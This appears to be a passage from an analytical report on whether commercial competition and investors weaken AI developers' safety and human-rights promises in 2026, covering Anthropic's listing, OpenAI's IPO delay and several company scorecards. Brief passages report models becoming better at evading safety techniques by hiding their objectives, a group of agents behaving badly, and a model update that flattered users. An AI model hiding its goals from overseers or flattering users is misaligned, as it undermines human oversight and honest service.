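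On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Last, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and left the other two to joint action.

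Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed that development needed to slow, according to Hindustan Times. Altman promised evaluators similar access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) did not mention Hassabis but called it a rare moment of agreement among three competitors.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he changed his mind about a slowdown because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He also wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks worse. He was describing the industry, however, and did not say that Anthropic had lowered any particular standard.

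Public promises by rivals can create the mutual expectation of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh's model requires. But the four chief executives did not say how much they would slow down or when they would start, and neither did the White House accord later that month. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The release did not break any promise, since Amodei had written that pacing does not mean stopping training, but it shows how hard it would be to detect a broken one.

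### Sceptics of the warnings

President Trump suspected other motives but did not say what they were. "You have a lot of negative forces that are bringing it up," he told reporters on 13 September, adding that they were "bringing up things that won't happen". His administration opposes a slowdown because it wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and he wrote later that month, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Developers would need the government's permission for some forms of cooperation on a slowdown, so his view matters whether or not his suspicion is justified.

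Other sceptics suggested that the companies had financial reasons to wait before listing. Both had rising computing bills and were competing for business customers, so a listing would have exposed their accounts at a bad moment. If this was the main reason, the two companies should have behaved alike. OpenAI did wait, but Anthropic, whose chief executive had led the call to slow down, went ahead in November.

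A third suspicion is that regulation would favor the leading companies. Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that a company with $81 billion from a share sale can easily pay for government tests and resident evaluators, while a laboratory still trying to catch up cannot. This is a real advantage for the leaders, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary, because the most worrying developer in the race models is one that cannot afford to check a dangerous system.

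Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the prospect of AI automating its own research seriously, but do not assume it will end in superintelligence. They want institutional reform and more work on society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. Their position makes the suspicion about motives less important, because a government could prepare hospitals, banks and courts for AI's failures without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

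### Altman's reason for not listing

Altman told Fortune on 12 September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public because of the work required on safety. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying, "I would say not 2026." Some reports changed "ill-advised" to "inappropriate".

He was more explicit at the end of the month. According to Raj, he said that going public while OpenAI's models were improving so fast could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, and that he did not want OpenAI to "barrel, all guns blazing, towards an IPO". This is the closest thing to fourth-grade evidence about investors, because the head of the best-known developer said publicly that shareholders' expectations could work against safety.

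But Altman was predicting a pressure, and he did not say it had already weakened anything. OpenAI may also have given up little with this decision. StartupCafe reported that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff a month earlier that the company might list in 2027, or sooner if business grew strongly. OpenAI also still depended on investors while it stayed private, since it was asking them for at least $30 billion at the time. Private investors also expect growth, but they can be more patient than stock market investors, and they don't set a new price every second.

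Altman added that it would be "kind of bad for the world" if OpenAI waited too long to go public. He did not say what evidence of safety would be enough, so when OpenAI goes public, nobody will be able to check whether it met his condition.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. SpaceX's list filled 38 pages. Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, so length alone is poor evidence of candour.

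In its S-1, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its ability to measure whether the models behave as intended "may decline as a result". Anthropic added that AI might progress faster than it could evaluate and safeguard new models. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

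Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Tech Trenches quotes its warning that such measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Anthropic had a strong reason to word these claims carefully, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring a lawsuit. The warnings confirm that the company sees safety measures as a possible disadvantage. However, a prospectus lists almost anything that might go wrong, and the warnings do not show that Anthropic had weakened its safety measures to avoid that disadvantage.

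Mowshowitz found a sharper conflict. In his reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this plan failed. Amodei has written that full recursive self-improvement without human involvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. The plan is consistent with this warning if people keep control of the process. But Anthropic's investors are paying for the process to go as far as possible, and for now Anthropic decides when it becomes too dangerous.

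Human rights came up mainly as a political issue. Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance, and told investors that its refusal to drop its two exceptions for the Pentagon could damage its reputation and sales. Risk disclosures are a poor substitute for human rights due diligence because they describe how harm to other people could hurt shareholders, and can leave out harm that costs the company nothing. Investors who want to know about such harm need separate human rights checks.

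### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Public shareholders have little voting power at Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's shares, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote, as Fortune explained when the prospectus appeared. The founders lose this power once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens their personal interest in a high share price.

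Under this structure, shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a model by replacing its directors. Whether the structure protects safety depends on the people it empowers. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks the Trust's members are better suited to good corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

Investors can also put pressure on a company without voting, by selling their shares. Employees hold shares too, so a falling price makes it harder to hire and keep them. The strongest pressure may come from contracts for computing power. Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, but many of its costs are fixed, and it warned in its prospectus that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. A founder's 50.1% of the vote does not remove the company's obligation to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month.

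### Listing in a falling market

Two weeks after the fall of 5 November, Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had first proposed. They rose 17% on the first day, while the Nasdaq lost more than 2%. Anthropic received about $79 billion. The company had been preparing the sale since June at the latest, and people had expected it to come after the midterm elections, although the date also fits the view that AI is a bubble and that companies will sell shares quickly before the money runs out.

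Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The timing is consistent with the share sale hurrying the release, but it could also be coincidence, since Anthropic had released another model in September and developers release models so often that one will fall near almost any date. Without complaints from testers about a shortened schedule, like those from OpenAI's testers in 2024 and 2025, the evidence remains at the first grade.

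On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds stronger than the safety framework of February 2026, in which Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on its rivals. But Amodei made this promise in a speech and gave no threshold that an outsider could check.

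### The delay of 30 November

The first test of that promise came eleven days later, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. According to Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's behavior, and no incident had caused the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

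As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100, including leaders of its capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Meta, Twitter and Microsoft did the opposite in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic had just received about $79 billion, which supports the idea that a company with plenty of money can afford to be more careful.

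Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how long the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fast progress would do more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

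Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days are compatible, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead over its competitors and still make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous system. Lifland's figure matters more for everyone else's safety, but Anthropic's loss matters more for whether competition weakens promises, since a company that gives up part of its lead has resisted some competitive pressure. Lifland's group wants the American government to pause AI research and negotiate with China, so it was always likely to find a single company's delay too small, but it also praised the waiting period and published its model's assumptions.

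Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had recently postponed a training run "for more than a month", describing this as a risk to the business. The products that bring in money arrived on time. The blogger concedes that something was probably delayed, because inventing a delay in a prospectus would be legally dangerous. If so, the delay was real before it became useful publicity, and Anthropic chose it while it was still trying to sell shares.

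Anthropic has given up more. Amodei wrote in October that it held back Mythos from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. On 30 November he wrote that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", but that developers can also compete to be the most responsible. He says that when people turn down other companies to join Anthropic and tell them which of its safety practices attracted them, those companies become much more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but considers even the best current practice far from adequate. He also objects that a company has to race to the front to have the most influence of this kind.

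Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced many funds to buy. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay five weeks earlier. But investors had paid more than the expected price for the shares despite that warning, which suggests that, in this case at least, a six-week delay for caution did not deter them.

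## What surveys of many companies show

The companies in the cases drew attention because something went wrong or a court made their files public. Surveys also cover companies that nobody has sued, so they can show whether the cases are typical. But researchers can usually score only what companies publish, and they notice a missing report more easily than a shortened test. None of the surveys measures how much competition a company faces.

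### Principles without assessments

The widest survey, reported in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, covers 200 influential technology companies, including chip makers, telephone operators and social networks. By 2025, 77 of them (38%) had published principles for ethical AI. Only 41 included respect for human rights in those principles, and 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI it builds, buys or uses.

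Companies may have carried out human-rights assessments of their AI without disclosing them. Some say they make such assessments, but they rarely disclose the scope, the groups affected or the results. An assessment that Microsoft commissioned of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies came closest to the survey's standard, but none of the 200 companies disclosed as much about its AI as a whole as the UN Guiding Principles ask.

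Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. This slowdown is little evidence of a retreat under pressure at OpenAI or Google, because the nine include Logitech, Kyocera and the telephone operator Tele2, and none of them makes a leading chatbot. Uber, Spotify and the chip maker TSMC still have no principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance warned in *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) that progress could stop as the United States and the European Union loosen their rules, which is a political explanation rather than a competitive one. Also, the companies most willing to publish principles had probably already done so.

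Over a longer period, the number of companies with AI principles has risen. Of the 100 companies in the survey in 2020, 14 had principles that year, 15 a year later and 30 by early 2023. Across all 200 companies, the number rose from 44 in early 2023 to 71 in September 2024 and 77 in 2025. This rise suggests that the race has not led companies overall to abandon ethical statements. But a statement of principles requires little and delays no product, so a company in a hurry has no reason to withdraw it.

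The number of companies whose principles mention human rights rose from about 31 of 52 in 2023 to about 38 of 71 in 2024. The share fell from 60% to 53% because newcomers mentioned human rights less often.

### Pressure cannot displace what never existed

Showing that competition weakened a promise requires evidence of an earlier, stronger version. Such versions exist for safety, including Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause and OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models, but the surveys record none for human rights impact assessments. Two years before ChatGPT, most large technology companies had not even published principles.

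Competition could still have stopped companies from starting assessments. The survey allows a rough check because it also covers telephone operators and chip makers, which have rivals but do not have to answer a competitor's chatbot launch within weeks. They published no comprehensive assessments either. The pressure to respond that quickly therefore cannot explain why every company surveyed lacks one, though it may be an additional reason at the few developers that face it. The cost of an assessment, the risk of publishing an embarrassing result and the lack of a legal duty are better explanations because they apply to all 200 companies.

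SAP, which sells business software, requires an ethics assessment for every AI project and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. An internal ethics assessment falls short of a published human rights impact assessment, but SAP's experience shows that a large company can examine its AI projects routinely and that cost alone is no excuse for not doing so. The European Union may eventually make assessments of some AI systems compulsory. The World Benchmarking Alliance expected this in 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

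Amnesty International's May 2026 briefing *Unlawful by Design* attributes rights infringements to how generative AI is designed and the data used to train it, rather than to haste caused by competition. If that is right, a developer could double its testing time and still infringe people's rights, because it chose the data before testing began. Developers were already training models on text copied from the web before ChatGPT, so the competition that followed its release cannot have started the practice. The controls on military customers that OpenAI described to Amnesty in May 2026 would not correct a fault in the training data.

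Amnesty's explanation fits privacy and discrimination better than the other cases. Shorter testing may explain why nobody caught ChatGPT's flattery, but not why a model has absorbed personal details. Design and haste can also work together, since a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to collect as much data as its rivals do, and the surveys cannot separate the two causes.

### Grades for safety

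Companies had made safety promises that they could weaken. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They relied on public documents, press reports and a questionnaire to the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

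The reviewers found that only five of the nine companies had a safety framework, and that four of those five, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. The fifth, xAI, had thresholds that the reviewers considered "effectively non-binding". One reviewer observed that, under all the developers' frameworks, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The reviewers worked from the published frameworks, whose clauses about rivals are already familiar, so their finding adds little evidence about why the companies retreated, but it does show how common the retreat was.

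No company had run a human uplift trial, the slowest kind of test, on the flagship model under review. These trials compare what people can do with an AI model and without it, for example in planning a dangerous laboratory procedure. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing fitted with use by its own staff, and it said that some testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Companies in a hurry would skip slow tests first, but they might also skip these trials because they are expensive and often inconclusive, as Anthropic found.

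The grades hardly reflect the retreat. Of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had graded a year earlier, six scored higher in July 2026 and only xAI scored lower. Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66, on a scale where an A is 4.0, in a year when it made most of its promise to pause conditional. That promise is a small part of what the reviewers looked at, and a company can make up for losing it by publishing more. Four companies' letter grades fell and one rose between December 2025 and July 2026, but the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military work in that time. Small changes in a grade are therefore poor evidence that a company became more or less careful.

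The institute designed the index on the assumption that the race explanation is true, so the index cannot test it. The institute writes in its summary that "competitive pressures may reward profits over safety", and that the grades are meant to counter this by putting companies' reputations at stake. The panel also leans toward the institute's views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its fears, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. This probably made the grades for "existential safety" harsher, and no company got better than a D+. The panel's views matter less for the finding about promises to pause, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

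Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. It argued that these customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors". The objection has some force for indicators such as protecting safeguards from later training, since a company cannot control a model that others have downloaded. It applies much less to the lack of a safety framework, which any company could write. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models but scored higher than Mistral. Max Tegmark said his staff at the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting the questionnaire answered, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

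Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer either. xAI had answered in earlier years, so its silence is a small step back. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This affects how to read the cases, because outsiders learned of OpenAI's shortened tests mainly from its staff. A company whose staff are afraid to talk would produce fewer such reports, even if its tests were shorter.

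The July edition of the index does not cover the summer's incidents or the pauses and delays that followed. The Future of Life Institute has usually published another edition late in the year, but in early December 2026 its home page still listed the July one.

### What companies disclosed about their promises

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether companies keep their promises by turning the White House commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators. They searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 and found that the sixteen signatories met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. Some may have kept their security measures secret for good reason, so a zero here means only that the company had not disclosed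 enough to meet any indicator.

The answers suggest that companies act more willingly when doing so helps sell their models. All sixteen described their models' abilities, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. OpenAI missed five indicators, including one on giving its trust and safety teams enough authority or resources. A few months later, it overruled testers who had doubts about an update that made its model flatter users.

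A company can score well and still do serious harm. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing the opposite. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although that same year its leaders were deciding to let teenagers have romantic conversations with its chatbots.

A team that includes two of the same researchers scores developers' openness each year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates thirteen companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and sell their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement, because the team added companies that had never taken part, such as xAI, and raised the standard for several indicators,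 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

But some of the decline was real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and that the company published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025.

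Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Rivals could profit from knowing about the data and computing power, so competition is a plausible reason for that secrecy. Lawsuits are another, because a company that lists the books it copied helps the authors who sue it. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit of this kind.

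### Whether companies under more competition score worse

The table compares six developers across these scorecards. The White House score is the share of indicators for which the researchers found public evidence. The transparency column shows the change in points out of 100, and the safety columns use a grade scale on which an A is 4.0.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency, 2024 to 2025 | Safety, July 2025 | Safety, July 2026 |
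|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | -5 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | -14 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | -6 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | -29 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | Not scored in 2024 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | -37 | Not graded | 0.33 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the closest rivals for the most capable model, and they score highest on safety, so these numbers do not fit the simple claim that the companies racing hardest behave worst. Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories. That comparison is not quite fair, because the commitments suit companies that build the most powerful models, and companies such as Palantir and Salesforce had less to report.

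The table is a better fit for the race models' prediction about companies that are behind. Meta, xAI and Mistral trail the leaders and score worst on safety, and Meta and Mistral lost the most points on transparency. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) described the same gap between three leaders and the rest. But companies that are behind can score badly for other reasons. Mistral objects to the method, xAI's owner dislikes restrictions, and the youngest companies have had less time to write policies. Meta has plenty of money and experience, so being young or short of money doesn't explain its scores.

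Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher on openness. The top three companies on the transparency index all do, and one of them, IBM, scored 95, the highest score ever. This supports the view that business customers can demand more information than users of a free app can. It also somewhat supports the race explanation, because IBM is not competing to build the most powerful chatbot.

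Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, not on pressures common to the whole industry. They point to scores ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image generator Midjourney. But companies face different levels of competition, which could also explain the range. To find out, researchers would need to measure this competition, for example by how quickly each company's customers leave after a rival's launch, and then track the company's promises over several years. Nobody has done this for the companies in these scorecards.

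The scores also offer little support for the idea that dependence on investors weakens companies' commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI, which needed outside money, score higher on the White House commitments and on safety than Google and Meta, which did not. If a need for funds were the main cause, Anthropic and OpenAI should tend to score lower. However, four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and a high score does not show that a company is keeping all its promises.

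None of the three scorecards includes Character.AI, which was too small to count among the leading developers. A survey of large companies can therefore miss a product that greatly harms a few people. The safety index also has no indicator for human rights impact assessments, so a company could improve its grade without consulting the people its products might hurt.

### Investors who ask for assessments

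In 2023, Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre surveyed twelve venture capital firms and start-up accelerators that were early backers of generative AI. Only one reported checking for human-rights risks before it invested. Investors can ask a company questions that the public cannot, and these firms had influence when the start-ups were small and their products unfinished, which is when changing a design is cheapest.

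Investors in large listed companies have been more active. The World Benchmarking Alliance convenes a coalition that had 32 investor members managing $6.9 trillion in 2022 and 64 managing $11.3 trillion in November 2025. These totals cover all the assets they manage, not just AI investments. The members first asked 44 companies to publish AI principles, and 19 did so within a year and a half. Since 2024 they have also pressed for human rights impact assessments, especially of risky uses.

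Some companies said privately that the coalition had prompted them to publish AI principles or to do so sooner. This is evidence that the coalition has influence, but the World Benchmarking Alliance runs both the coalition and the survey that measures its success. Companies are also more willing to talk than to publish. ASML and TSMC, for example, talked to the investors but still have no published AI principles.

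Of the 76 companies that the investors had approached by late 2025, 52 replied in some way and 31 agreed to a meeting. The largest were the hardest to reach. Of the five biggest technology companies, only Microsoft actively engaged, while Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta had poor records. A company with huge profits has little need to please any one group of shareholders, so market pressure that might improve conduct has the least effect on the companies whose products reach the most people.

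Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The votes usually do not bind the company, but a large minority can embarrass its board. In 2025, more than 26% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on whether the company's human rights due diligence works. A similar proposal is due for a vote on 8 December 2026. Its filers hold more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as last year's filers held, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by the proposal's supporters. That is a small stake in a company that earned $133.7 billion in its last financial year, and the board recommends voting against the proposal, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

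As their main example, the supporters say that Microsoft's first review missed the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians, and that a second review found it only after press reports. If their account is accurate, due diligence failed at a company that takes it more seriously than most of its peers, and nothing in it suggests a rushed launch.

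Other shareholder votes had mixed results. At Palantir, 56% of investors who were not insiders supported a human rights impact assessment, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. That figure excludes insiders' votes, so the proposal did not necessarily pass. In June 2026, Shopify's shareholders rejected a proposal on responsible AI that the board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). OpenAI is still private, so the public cannot file shareholder proposals there, and Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on most questions.

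American regulators are also making shareholder proposals a less reliable route. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission said they would mostly stop judging whether a company may leave a proposal off the ballot. A company now only has to state that it has a reasonable basis for doing so (Mondaq, *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience And Takeaways For The 2027 Season*, 2026). Some companies that excluded proposals faced shareholder lawsuits or risked losing votes for their directors. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting proposals while the commission moves to end federal oversight of them. At companies that make no such promise, investors may have to go to court to get a vote on a human rights assessment.
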